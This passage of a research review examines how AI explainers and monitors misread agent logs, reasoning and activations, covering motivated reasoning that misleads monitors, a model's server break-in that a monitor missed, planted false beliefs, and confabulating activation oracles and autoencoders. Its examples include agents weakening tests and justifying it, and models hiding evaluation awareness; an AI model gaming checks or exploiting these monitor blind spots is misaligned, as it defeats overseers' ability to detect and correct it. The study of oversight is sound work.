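Ratings depended much less on who the prompt said wrote the code than on where the code appeared. In fresh conversations, average ratings usually stayed within half a point out of ten whether the prompt credited the rating model, another model or nobody. Khullar and colleagues were testing whether a label could create a bias in a fresh conversation, where there was little bias to remove, so their result doesn't contradict that of Kumaran and colleagues, who removed a bias by crediting another model.

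Both studies support giving the log to a separate explainer in a fresh conversation, which is less risky than asking the agent to summarize its work at the end of its own session. Even a separate explainer may need a carefully arranged prompt. In some computer-use tests, ratings shifted when the prompt placed actions written by other sources in the rater's part of the conversation. Khullar and colleagues used short, simple scenarios, so the size of the effect in long agent sessions is unknown.

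### Impartial but easily misled

Being impartial doesn't help an explainer notice that a record is false. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) altered the chain of thought in half of their examples and warned four open reasoning models that someone might have done so. The models did only modestly better than guessing, and often no better, even when the researchers had deleted the second half of the reasoning. They detected changes to another model's reasoning about as well as changes to their own. Without a warning, they performed at chance.

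How often models found a change depended on its type. On one set of questions, when told that the researchers had inserted an irrelevant step, models found it between 42.5% and 89.5% of the time. When the researchers had deleted or reworded a step, models located the change less than 10% of the time. A good rewording may leave nothing wrong to report, so those misses matter less. Missed deletions are more worrying, because an explainer may accept a false log entry if the one line that contradicts it is missing.

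An explainer has no earlier choice to defend, which may also make it easier to persuade. When advice contradicted Gemma's first answer, Gemma changed its answer 39% of the time if the first answer was visible and 85% of the time if it was hidden. With the first answer hidden, contrary advice also reduced Gemma's confidence in that answer about 2.6 times as much as it should have under Bayes' rule. An explainer might similarly give too much weight to a confident label in the log.

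### A false entry in the log

Suppose the coding agent in the invented example considered either repairing the date calculation or changing what counts as a passing test. It chose to change the test, but a faulty logging program recorded that it chose the repair. The overseer asks why the agent chose the repair. A fluent explainer could answer that the repair dealt with the cause of the error, which is a good reason for a decision the agent never made.

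False entries can arise without an attacker. In a case described earlier, a small model summarizing a record turned a rejected request into a standing rule. How much an explainer can do about such an error depends on how much of the original record it can access.

| What the explainer can see | An account that fits the record | An account that defends the false entry |
|---|---|---|
| The false entry and the agent's reasoning | "The entry says the agent repaired the calculation, but its reasoning chose to change the test." | "The agent weighed both plans and chose the repair." |
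| The false entry and the list of changed files | "The entry says the agent repaired the calculation, but only the test file changed." | "The agent updated the test file as part of the repair." |
| The false entry alone | "The log records a repair but gives no reason for it." | "The agent chose the repair because it dealt with the cause." |

The prediction is that explainers will justify the false entry more often when they can see less of the original record. None of the studies in this section tested this prediction on a model explaining another system. Wu's results with and without reasons make it plausible, as does Shkolnikov's finding that explanations followed whichever choice was in the conversation. But six of Wu's models caught almost every false statement with only a letter as evidence, and explainers built on similar models might do equally well with a short log.

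The case where the explainer sees the list of changed files would be the most informative. If a capable explainer can see the agent's reasoning, it only has to compare two statements. If it sees only the entry, it can't discover the error, so repeating the entry would be ignorance, although inventing a reason would still be confabulation. The list of files contains enough evidence to show that the entry is false, but the explainer has to look for the conflict when the overseer's question is worded as if there were none.

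Researchers could give a log with a false entry to both the agent that did the work, in its original conversation, and a separate explainer in a new one. If the agent defended the entry more often, attachment to its own choices would be a likely cause. If both defended it equally often, a separate explainer would not solve the problem, and the company would do better to store the agent's reasoning and file changes with each recorded decision.

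## Accepting the observed system's own justification

Storing an agent's reasoning with its decisions lets an explainer check a false entry against that reasoning, but the reasoning often includes the agent's own justification for what it did. Suppose the coding agent in the invented example had written, just before editing the test file, "These pass criteria look outdated, so updating them is part of the fix." An explainer that reports "The agent updated outdated pass criteria" is repeating the agent's unsupported, harmless explanation as fact.

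Requiring explainers to quote the log wouldn't stop them from accepting the agent's justification, because that justification is in the log. They would need to quote something other than the agent's opinion of its own work, such as an engineer's message saying that the criteria had changed.

### Training a model against its later instructions

In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) studied how such justifications arise and whether they mislead a monitor. They call reasoning "motivated" when the reasoner already has an outcome in mind and works toward it by stressing reasons in favor and playing down reasons against.

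The researchers trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, with reinforcement learning, which rewards certain outputs to make similar ones more likely. In one of five tasks, they rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests. In the other four, they rewarded it for always recommending one kind of option: the risky one, the safe one, the immediate payoff, or the larger but later payoff. In each of ten rounds, the model wrote 16 replies to every prompt, and the researchers used the best- and worst-scoring replies as examples of what to do and what to avoid. They did not directly reward or penalize the chain of thought, except to penalize bad formatting.

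They then tested each model with a "constitution" in its prompt, a list of principles that opposed its training. For example, a model trained to take the immediate payoff was told to favor long-term benefit. The longer the models had trained, the less they followed the constitution and the more they twisted its principles to fit what they had learned. One model reasoned that a racist essay would be good for society because it would anger people and so raise awareness of racism.

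A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rated the reasoning from 1 (genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). In a sample of 50 ratings, 46 were within one point of a researcher's rating. In four of the tasks, the prompt made rationalizing easier by asking the model what it thought the right answer was before guiding it through the principles. Without that step, the models obeyed more often on average, but in most settings they still obeyed less as training went on.

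### One monitor, with and without the reasoning

Howe and Carroll next used the original Llama 3 8B as a monitor, because companies often use small, cheap models for this job. The monitor read the constitution and judged whether the final answer followed its spirit, first with the reasoning and then without it. The researchers counted the cases in which it caught a violation from the answer alone but approved the answer after reading the reasoning. The count rose over training in all five tasks. Self-attribution bias can't explain this, since the monitor was not judging its own work.

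The count could have risen even if the justifications had become no more convincing, because the trained models also broke the constitution more often as training went on, which gave the monitor more violations to approve. The count also leaves out any cases in which the reasoning helped the monitor catch a violation, so it doesn't show whether the monitor did worse overall. But the monitor judged the same answer both times, so unless its verdicts varied by chance, the reasoning must have changed them.

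A stronger monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, did much better. The reasoning misled it in at most two of about 60 cases, however long the model had trained. Howe and Carroll point out that letting a small monitor handle most cases and pass the doubtful ones to a stronger model would fail here, because the small monitor would not treat a case as doubtful if it found the justification convincing.

Checking whether the chain of thought is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its answer, would not solve the problem either. The model may have used the same slanted reasoning it wrote down, which would make the chain of thought both faithful and misleading.

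### A current monitor reading a stronger agent

Even a capable explainer may accept a poor justification, despite what the Gemini result suggests. In the more recent PyPI incident described earlier, Claude Mythos 5 kept writing that the internet it was attacking was simulated. Anthropic later ran a monitor built on Claude Opus 4.8 over the session, and it flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the user's messages, the tool calls and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

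Opus 4.8 is far more capable than either of Howe and Carroll's monitors, but it had a harder question to answer. A recommendation to take the immediate payoff plainly breaks a rule to favor the long term. Opus 4.8 had to decide whether a server break-in was part of a cybersecurity exercise, where breaking in is the goal, or a real attack that would do serious harm, and it could find an answer in the observed system's own reasoning.

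The comparison covers a single harmful session. With the reasoning removed, the monitor might also flag many legitimate exercises, which would make the 50% less impressive. The comparison is still the closest thing to direct evidence that a current model can miss an anomaly because it accepts another system's account of it.

Such reasoning need not look suspicious. *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026) describes models in which researchers had planted a false belief about what the user had asked for. The models reasoned coherently and in a helpful tone, and gently blamed the user for the mix-up. A monitor could catch the problem only by comparing the output with the original request, and only if the task had a checkable answer. When warned, the models discussed the conflict in their reasoning but then ignored it. An explainer that reports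 "The agent considered the risk carefully before proceeding" may therefore describe the agent's written reasoning accurately but still falsely reassure the overseer.

### Finding rationalization in the activations

A convincing justification may still leave signs in a model's activations. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, looked for them in three small open models. They asked each multiple-choice question once on its own and once with a hint toward one option, such as a statement that an expert had picked it. They then labeled each response by comparing the two answers, as shown here for a hint toward B.

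| Answer without the hint | Answer with a hint toward B | Label |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | Motivated |
| B | B | Aligned |
| A | A | Resistant |

It is hard to tell the first two rows apart by reading the hinted session, because the model argues for B and chooses it in both. To distinguish them, Mirtaheri and Belkin trained probes, which are statistical models that predict a label from activations. A probe that used activations from the end of the reasoning did better than a GPT-5 nano monitor that read the full text, though its lead was smaller on Llama than on Qwen and Gemma. A probe that used only activations from before the reasoning began did about as well as the monitor.

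In one test, a probe trained on Qwen's activations predicted which option the hint had named. Its accuracy was 99% at the start of the reasoning, fell almost to chance in the middle, and rose to 95% near the end, although the text never mentioned the hint. The high accuracy at the start suggests that the models often already favored the hinted answer when they began to reason.

The comparison favors the probes. Mirtaheri and Belkin left out reasoning that openly mentioned the hint, which a text monitor would catch most easily. They also trained the probes on thousands of labeled examples, while GPT-5 nano, a small model, had only instructions. A stronger text monitor might do as well as the probes. The study also didn't test long agent sessions. A probe needs access to the model's activations, which many overseers don't have. Unlike tools that put activations into words, it returns only a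 score, so the overseer would still have to find out what the agent had done.

### Flagging the wrong thing

A monitor that trusts reasoning less is not necessarily more accurate. In *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave six open models multiple-choice questions with cues toward a wrong answer, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite check the reasoning and responses for misbehavior. They reported that missed cases, in which the model switched to the cued answer and the monitor did not flag it, made up 1% to 4% of the total, depending on the model. False alarms, in which the monitor flagged a model that had kept its original answer, made up 31% to 59%.

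Yang and colleagues suspect that the monitor gave too much weight to details such as whether the reasoning mentioned a cue, and too little to what the model did in the end. If so, the monitor could flag a model that wrote "The metadata says B, but my calculation gives A" just for mentioning the metadata. The monitor also made the opposite mistake. In one example, a model admitted, without any cover story, that it had relied on misleading metadata, and the monitor called this reasonable.

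The low figure for missed cases is not evidence of skill, because a monitor that flagged most outputs at random would also score low. The paper calculates this figure by multiplying the share of outputs the monitor left unflagged by the share of answers that switched to the cue. The figure for false alarms is the share flagged multiplied by the share of answers that stayed the same. If a model followed the cue in 20% of cases and kept its answer in 60%, a monitor that flagged 90% of outputs at random would score 2% for missed cases and 54% for false alarms. The actual monitor scored 2.28% and 54.70% on Qwen3-14B.

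As a possible fix, Yang and colleagues also trained a small monitor to support its judgments with evidence. It did well on a score that combines the two figures, but a monitor that never flagged anything would score about 89 out of 100 for the same imaginary model, so it is hard to say how much the training helped.

### What overseers lose without the reasoning

An agent's reasoning is still useful evidence for explainers, despite Howe and Carroll's findings, because models often write down things that their answers and actions don't reveal. According to *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), a monitor that reads only the final answer misses 55.4% of the cases in which a model states in its reasoning that a misleading hint influenced it. For some models, including GPT-OSS-120B, it misses more than 90%. Reading the reasoning has limits too, since in 11.8% of the cases where a hint had an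 influence, the model mentioned that influence in neither its reasoning nor its answer.

*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026), which studies models that pass text through the same layers several times, also finds that monitors do much worse when they can't see the model's reasoning. In several examples, a small model's reasoning plainly linked its answer to a cue, but its final answer left out that link.

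Agents' actions can be just as uninformative. In another incident Anthropic assessed, an internal research model broke into outside companies' systems. The Opus 4.8 monitor would have flagged that session, but probably only because the model had noticed the harm and written about it. A separate monitor, which checks each action before the agent takes it, would have blocked just 7% of the model's actions. Anthropic thinks this may be because the session looked so much like an ordinary exercise.

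*Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) also reports that seeing an agent's reasoning helped monitors when the agent revealed a hidden side task in its reasoning but not in its tool calls. Its main tests still use actions alone, because reasoning may be unfaithful or unavailable. Unavailable reasoning may be a growing problem. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought was substantially harder to monitor than its predecessors', and that the model could do many more tasks without one. An explainer for such a model would have to rely more on behavior even if its reasoning were faithful.

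Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, ask AI developers to report how well monitors perform with actions only, with reasoning only and with both. They want one test scenario to involve biased reasoning, and they ask for results for each scenario as well as an overall score. An invented example shows why the breakdown matters. Suppose that 100 sessions contain misconduct and a monitor catches 50 of them from the actions alone. When it also sees the reasoning, it catches 30 more in which the agent states what it is doing, but it approves 10 that it had caught before. The total rises from 50 to 70, and the overall score alone would not reveal the 10 lost cases.

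### Two judgments of the same session

An overseer can use both versions. In that example, flagging a session whenever either judgment flags it would catch 80, but it would also combine the false alarms from both. That could be a serious problem with a monitor like the one Yang and colleagues tested.

An explainer could apply the same idea by describing and judging the session from the request, the tool calls and the file changes before reading the agent's reasoning. It would then read the reasoning and report any change in its judgment. For the invented example, it might write: "The agent changed what counts as a pass, and the tests then passed in 0.01 seconds. Judged by its actions, it weakened the test. It wrote that the criteria were outdated, but nothing else in the log supports this." The overseer then learns the agent's reason and can tell that it isn't the explainer's finding.

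This is an inference from studies of monitors, which gave verdicts or scores. None of the studies tested explainers that write an account for an overseer. The first judgment should also come from a model that has not yet seen the observed system's reasoning, because a model that has seen it may be unable to ignore it when told to.

The agent's reason will sometimes be true. If the criteria really were outdated, the explainer can use the agent's remark to decide where to look for support, perhaps in the file's history or an engineer's message.

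## Explainers that read a model's internal activity

An agent's written reasoning may be slanted or missing, but the agent computes activations whenever it runs. An overseer with access to these activations can use an explainer to put them into words, without relying on the agent's account of itself. The explainer is still a language model with its own prior, though. Its output is also harder to check than a summary of a log, because activations are long lists of numbers that nobody can read directly.

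### Two designs

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations. In the design that Anthropic describes, the oracle usually starts as a copy of the observed system. To ask what an agent was representing as it edited a test file, an overseer would go through four steps:

1. Run the agent's model on the session and record its activations, one list of numbers for each token.
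2. Write a prompt for the oracle that contains a question and one placeholder token for each recorded activation.
3. Run the oracle on this prompt, adding each recorded activation to the oracle's own activations at the matching placeholder, in an early layer.
4. Read the oracle's answer. The oracle has not seen the text of the session.

Oracles learn from questions with known answers. About 600,000 of the roughly one million examples ask for the words just before or after the activation's position in the text. Others ask about the observed system's instructions, such as an instruction to act like a pirate, or ask for a yes-or-no classification, such as whether a text is positive in tone.

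A natural language autoencoder needs no questions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built theirs from two copies of the observed system. One copy, the verbalizer, turns an activation into a few short paragraphs. The other, the reconstructor, turns the paragraphs back into an activation without seeing the original. Training has two stages:

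1. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and writes down what a language model might be thinking about at the end of each. Both copies learn from these descriptions, which teach the verbalizer to write readable text.
2. The verbalizer explains new activations, and the reconstructor rebuilds each activation from the explanation. The verbalizer earns more reward the closer the rebuilt activation is to the original, while the reconstructor learns to reduce the remaining error.

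The usual score is the share of variance explained:

share of variance explained = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activations ÷ average squared error of guessing the mean activation every time)

If guessing the mean gives an average squared error of 0.50 and the rebuilt activations have an error of 0.15, the score is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.70. A score of 0 means the text helped no more than guessing the mean, and a score of 1 means perfect reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' autoencoders typically scored 0.3 to 0.4 after the first stage and 0.6 to 0.8 after the second.

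### High scores for false text

The score depends only on whether the reconstructor can recover the activation. Suppose a verbalizer wrote "a banana recipe" for every passage about tax law. A reconstructor trained alongside it could learn to turn that phrase into tax-law activations, and the score would be high. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, make the general point that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation and still describe it wrongly.

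In 2026, researchers replicated the method on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They trained one autoencoder normally and another using deliberately false descriptions, written by Claude, in the first stage. The table compares both with Anthropic's autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Autoencoder | Share of variance explained | Accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, normal start | 0.70 | 7.6% |
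| Qwen2.5-7B, false start | 0.68 | 0.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.61 | 64% about themes, 28% about named entities, 24% about details |

The false start had almost no effect on reconstruction, but it left the autoencoder with about a tenth as many accurate claims. The second stage of training did little to correct this, raising the false-start autoencoder's accuracy from 0.08% to 0.7% and lowering the normal one's from 21% to 7.6%. The Opus autoencoder had the lowest reconstruction score and by far the most accurate text, but the comparison is loose because the two teams used different texts and judges.

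A small amount of true content may account for the score. Claude's false descriptions almost always quoted the last words of the passage correctly, and an autoencoder that learned to describe only the end of a passage scored 0.67. The replication also used one small model and a fifth of the usual training documents.

Training did remove some kinds of false content. When the researchers added "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every description in the first stage, the verbalizer stopped writing it within the first 100 of about 780 training steps. A sentence that never changes takes up space without carrying information about the activation. By the same reasoning, training should discourage a verbalizer from ending every explanation with "nothing unusual here". It would not discourage a false reassurance that varied with the activation, because the reconstructor could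 use it.

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) found that for each of four autoencoders Anthropic had released for open models, more than 75% of the claims in the explanations were unsupported by the source text or contradicted it. They also trained a similar autoencoder themselves. When a passage gave Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, its explanation instead gave "Kristopher Ellis" and "Tracy Ellzell". The released autoencoders' explanations were still informative, since a model that read only the explanation could pick the passage's true continuation from ten options at least 96% of the time.

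These figures may overstate the problem, because the judge compared claims with the source text and could have marked a true claim about the model's plans as unsupported. It is also unclear whether training makes explainers invent more claims. Lek and colleagues found that unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly the same.

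### Right about the theme, wrong about the detail

Inaccurate details are a particular problem for anomalies, because anomalies are often details. "A coding agent repairs a failing test" and "a coding agent weakens a failing test" have the same theme, but the overseer needs to know which is true.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether explanations can support this kind of distinction, using the autoencoder's own reconstructor as the judge. The reconstructor should do better than any person because it can compare its reconstruction with the real activation. It picked the right explanation over one written for a different conversation in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was the same explanation with one claim made false, it picked the original only 60.2% of the time across 35 comparisons (standard error 6.7 points), which is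 not clearly better than guessing. Denamganaï also assumed that the original explanations were true, but they may have contained false claims.

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) changed specific claims one at a time in another autoencoder's explanations and measured whether the reconstruction got worse. The reconstruction clearly got worse for only about 2% of 1,517 claims. The true share is probably higher, because the method often missed information known to be in an activation. But rewording an explanation made little difference, while removing its content words ruined the reconstruction, so the score seems to depend mostly on the explanation's general subject. If so, training does little to favor "weakens" over "repairs" in the verbalizer's explanations.

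### What autoencoders have found in audits

Despite these errors, autoencoders have helped Anthropic's auditors find real problems. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The explanations mentioned Russian well before the model replied, and before any obvious cue in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that some training examples paired translated prompts with untranslated answers, and later found some that did.

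In another case, Opus 4.6 itself left out an anomaly. A user asked it to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, despite instructions to report results accurately. The explanations suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool, and mentioned deception and incorrectness at the point where it answered. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read this as the model registering the discrepancy, not planning to deceive. A separate method that traces which internal features contribute to an output also indicated that the model had calculated the answer in advance.

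An explainer that read only the log could have caught the mismatch between 491 and 492. The activations added evidence, missing from the log, about why the mismatch happened.

The explanations also contained signs that Opus 4.6 recognized tests without saying so. The researchers sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript if any of the explanations mentioned an evaluation. More than 5% of transcripts met this standard on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned being tested. The rate was 4% for ordinary coding sessions, and it generally fell when the researchers rewrote test prompts to be more realistic. But the method can miss awareness. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, it detected less awareness than the model had expressed in writing.

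Fraser-Taliente and colleagues handle inaccurate details by reading for themes, giving more weight to claims that recur at neighboring tokens, and checking hypotheses by other means. Recurring claims were more often true. An overseer who reads the explanation at only one position may also miss the position that matters. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied autoencoders to models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it, and the explanations named the word at only 14% to 27% of positions.

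### Oracles that work from the nearby text

In Anthropic's tests, activation oracles also matched or beat the best earlier method on three of four auditing tasks. The four tasks included finding the secret word in a model trained for this hinting game.

*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026) reports much weaker results from released oracles on unfamiliar problems. Roughly half of the answers to one set of 77 questions about a model's reasoning were vague or generic. When asked for specifics, the oracles often invented them. One discussed the letters in "BANANA" while the observed model was solving a problem about arranging plates.

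Some correct answers were also less impressive than they looked. An oracle can reconstruct the text from the activations and then answer as any reader of that text would, which the researchers call text inversion. It can do this because so much of its training involves predicting nearby words. For example, if the text just before a pause mentions modular arithmetic, an oracle that reports uncertainty about modular arithmetic may only have recovered those words.

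To rule this out, the researchers built tasks in which the nearby text did not contain the answer. In one, Qwen3 32B worked on either a complete problem or one missing a necessary fact. The researchers chose phrases that appeared word for word in both sessions, such as "No, because it's a", and gave the oracle only the activations from those phrases. The oracle classified both sessions the same way in 53 of 54 pairs. When asked to predict answers to arithmetic problems, it kept producing the same few numbers regardless of the problem.

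Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, had already found a similar weakness in the benchmarks for earlier methods. One benchmark tested facts such as a country's currency. On average, a model that read only the original text did at least as well as methods that read another model's activations. High accuracy on that benchmark therefore could not show that an explainer had learned anything from the activations.

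### False statements and expected ones

An explainer's errors normalize anomalies only when they favor what would be expected. Most of the errors described so far are false statements without that bias. Naming the wrong king in a passage about Korean history, for example, doesn't make anything odd look ordinary. Some errors are false alarms. The oracle in the missing-fact test reported missing information 59% of the time when nothing was missing.

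The clearest example of that pull in an activation oracle involves censored topics in Chinese models. Qwen3 often lies or refuses to answer when users ask about subjects such as the 1989 killings at Tiananmen Square. The researchers asked an oracle what Qwen3 was hiding as it answered, and the oracle gave sensible answers about censorship. But the oracle was a modified Qwen3, so it had already learned the history. It sometimes revealed more when the researchers gave it no activations, and an ordinary copy of Qwen that read only the conversation did about as well as the oracle.

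The oracle had largely relied on its prior knowledge instead of the evidence. In this case, the expected answer happened to expose the censorship. But if Qwen3 had held an unusual belief about these events, the oracle might well have reported the familiar facts instead, and an overseer would not have learned about the belief. The test covered only three prompts, so it shows that the oracle can confuse its prior knowledge with the evidence, but not how often it does.

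Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues tested the same tendency with facts they controlled. They invented people whose nationality, favorite food and other traits fitted the stereotypes suggested by their names, then shuffled the traits and trained a model on the shuffled version. Overall, when other models read this model's activations, their answers matched the original, stereotyped traits better than the ones it had learned. For example, if it had learned that someone with an Irish-sounding name came from Japan, a model reading its activations would answer "Ireland" more often than "Japan".

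This is close to normalizing, since the expected fact replaces the surprising one. But the explainer may not be the only cause. The observed system started as an ordinary model with the same stereotypes, so its activations may have contained "Ireland" as well as "Japan".

### Learning to leave out what is always there

An explainer can also learn to ignore something because it is always present. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained versions of Qwen3-8B to hint at a secret word, such as "moon", without saying it. They then trained an oracle on each version's activations, thinking it might become an expert on that version.

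The opposite happened. On models trained only to give hints, an oracle trained on the original Qwen named the secret word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a model with a different secret and 35% for those trained on a model with the same secret. A probe could still detect the word inside the same-secret oracles, but they had learned not to report it. The differences were smaller on models trained to refuse questions about the secret, where all the oracles were less accurate.

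This suggests that training an explainer on the model under suspicion is risky. If the model has a constant fault, the explainer may learn to treat it as normal. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) reduce this risk by subtracting the original model's activations from those of the modified one and describing only the difference. This recovered the secret word for most of the models they tested. The subtraction gives the explainer a standard of normal behavior, which a request for a plain description does not. The method works only if the overseer has a trusted earlier version of the model, and it would not reveal a fault that both versions share.

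### Written answers that hide a signal

Oracles may also detect more than they report. In one of the difficult tests, the observed system had changed its answer to match a user's preference without admitting it, and the oracle could not reliably tell. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) found that oracles based on Qwen often answer "No" whatever the question. On a similar task, an oracle's written answers were right 50% of the time, no better than chance. But when the researchers ranked cases by how much probability the oracle gave to "Yes" relative to "No", a biased case ranked above an unbiased one 83% of the time.

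An explainer that habitually answers "No" would reassure an overseer who asked, "Is the model biasing its answer?" and alarm one who asked, "Is the model answering honestly?" Its "No" therefore doesn't mean it believes that nothing is wrong. Asking the question both ways would reveal the habit.

*Telling FIBS* (2026) reports a related problem with models that denied having a hidden goal. An oracle ranked a lie as more suspicious than an honest answer 80% to 100% of the time, depending on the model. But for five of the eight models, its scores for lies generally stayed below the halfway mark, so its verdict would usually have been that the model was honest. Setting a separate cutoff for each model, with a 2% false alarm rate, helped with some models but still caught only 18 of 282 lies from one model. An overseer would also need known honest answers from each model to set the cutoff.

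### Making the answers more reliable

Bauer and colleagues improved oracles mainly by changing the training questions. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a model's chain of thought in two and write questions about the second part that would be hard to answer from the text of the first. They also gave the oracle activations from several layers and made those activations stronger. On their benchmark, where 0 is chance, the score rose from 0.244 to 0.435. The new oracles were less vague and invented less, but both problems were still common.

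Asking the same question several times also helps show which answers to trust. On the secret-word task, a single answer was right 46.6% of the time. When Bauer and colleagues kept only the cases where at least 8 of 10 answers agreed, 94.3% were right, but only 19.4% of the cases were left. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026) likewise found that agreement across 20 answers gave the best-calibrated confidence when the oracle wrote freely. When the overseer could list the possible answers in advance, having the oracle score each one worked better.

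Checking for agreement between explanations filters out random inventions well, but it would not necessarily remove a bias toward expected answers. An oracle that gives the same few numbers for every arithmetic problem may be consistent but wrong each time. Claims that recur at neighboring tokens in an autoencoder's explanations may also be wrong, since a strong prior could produce the same ordinary explanation at every position. Scoring a list of possible answers is more promising if the overseer includes a harmful possibility, such as "the agent is weakening the test", alongside the harmless one, because otherwise the list may omit the anomaly.

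Dingeto proposes changing the observed system instead of the explainer. The developer chooses certain content and adds a penalty during training whenever a simple probe cannot find it in the activations. In a small language model trained this way, a separate probe reading the activations scored a true claim above a false one 96% of the time, compared with 82% for a model without the extra training. This could catch false claims about the chosen content, but developers would have to choose that content in advance.

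### Good explanation scores for an untrained network

Another kind of explainer describes one feature of a model at a time, such as a pattern of activation that appears when the text mentions cities. Researchers first use a sparse autoencoder to break the model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. A language model then writes a short explanation of a feature based on passages where it is active. Another model uses that explanation to predict where the feature will be active, and the explanation scores higher when the predictions are more accurate.

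*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied this procedure to trained language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and to copies whose parameters had been replaced with random numbers. The random copies could not produce sensible text, but in many settings their features earned explanation scores similar to those of the trained models, though the gap was wider in the smaller models. When the researchers gave each word a new random code every time it appeared, the scores fell to about chance, so the procedure does not give a high score to everything.

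The explanations of the random networks may have been accurate. The networks' features tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens, and "active on the word 'river'" can accurately describe such a feature. But the score did not show that the networks had learned nothing. A network of random numbers is about as anomalous as a language model can be, and an overseer who saw only the average score might not have known.

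Later work suggests that better measures can detect the difference. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched three randomly initialized models with a different method and found no coherent features, while the trained versions had clearly higher average scores. *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality* (2026) introduced a measure of how much a feature depends on context. When given one context-dependent feature and one single-token feature, the measure ranked them correctly in 73% to 84% of pairs. It also suggested that most of the effective features in a defense against harmful requests responded to a token's position rather than to harmful intent.

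*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares such results to a study in which a brain scan of a dead salmon seemed to show responses to human emotions. It argues that researchers should test each explanation against a specific alternative. For an explainer that reads activations, one alternative is that the activations did not affect what it wrote.

### Why a copy may be the best reader

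A model might explain its own activations better than another model could, an advantage researchers call privileged access. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several models to describe the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. They scored each description by how well it predicted where the pattern it described would be active, with 100 meaning a perfect correlation.

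| Explainer of Llama 3.1 8B | Single features, as in training | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.1 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 44.6 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 42.7 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 40.6 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 39.5 | 12.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, with activations converted to its own format | 45.2 | 33.8 |

The model and its close relatives did best, and the 70-billion-parameter model did worst on whole activations, despite being much larger. Part of the advantage seems to come from compatibility, because the larger model did almost three times as well once the researchers had trained a converter between the two models' activations (last row), though it still trailed the copy.

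In another test, they replaced an activation from one sentence, such as "Paris is the capital of", with one from a similar sentence, such as "Rome is the capital of", and trained explainers to predict how the output would change. Qwen's predictions exactly matched its own output 64.0% of the time, compared with 54.1% for Llama's predictions of Qwen's output. But a version of Qwen trained without the inserted activation was still right 59.9% of the time. Most of Qwen's accuracy therefore came from the sentence and what it had learned about its usual responses, not from reading the activation.

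A more capable model can also predict another model's answers better than that model can itself. When asked how Llama's answers would change without a hint, Qwen predicted them correctly 33.1% of the time, compared with 18.2% for Llama.

A copy of the observed system therefore often works well for reading its activations, but it also shares most of that system's knowledge and expectations. This made the censored-topics answers hard to interpret. The researchers who ran that test recommend also asking every oracle the same question without activations. If an oracle calls an edit to a test file "a routine repair" both with and without the activations, the answer probably reflects what it expects of coding agents in general.

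## How to test whether an explainer normalizes anomalies

A simple counterfactual test is to ask an oracle the same question with and without activations and check whether its account changes as it should. Researchers could do the same with whole logs by planting an anomaly in one copy of a log, leaving another copy alone, and comparing what explainers write about each. Raval and colleagues did part of this when they added false readings to their energy data.

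### Planting the anomaly

Suppose researchers begin with 100 logs of ordinary coding sessions that people have read and found unremarkable. They prepare three versions of each log:

- In the clean version, nothing changes.
- In the anomalous version, the agent edits the file that defines a passing test, and the tests then pass in 0.01 seconds instead of 40.
- In the harmless version, the agent makes the same edit and the tests finish just as fast, but the log also contains an engineer's request for the edit and an entry showing that the results came from a cache.

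An explainer that flagged everything would catch every planted anomaly, so the test also needs the harmless version, which such an explainer would wrongly flag. *Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (2026) describes an auditor meant to spot tampered AI systems from their outputs. The auditor flagged 52.6% of outputs from systems with tampered prompts and 54.0% of outputs from untampered systems.

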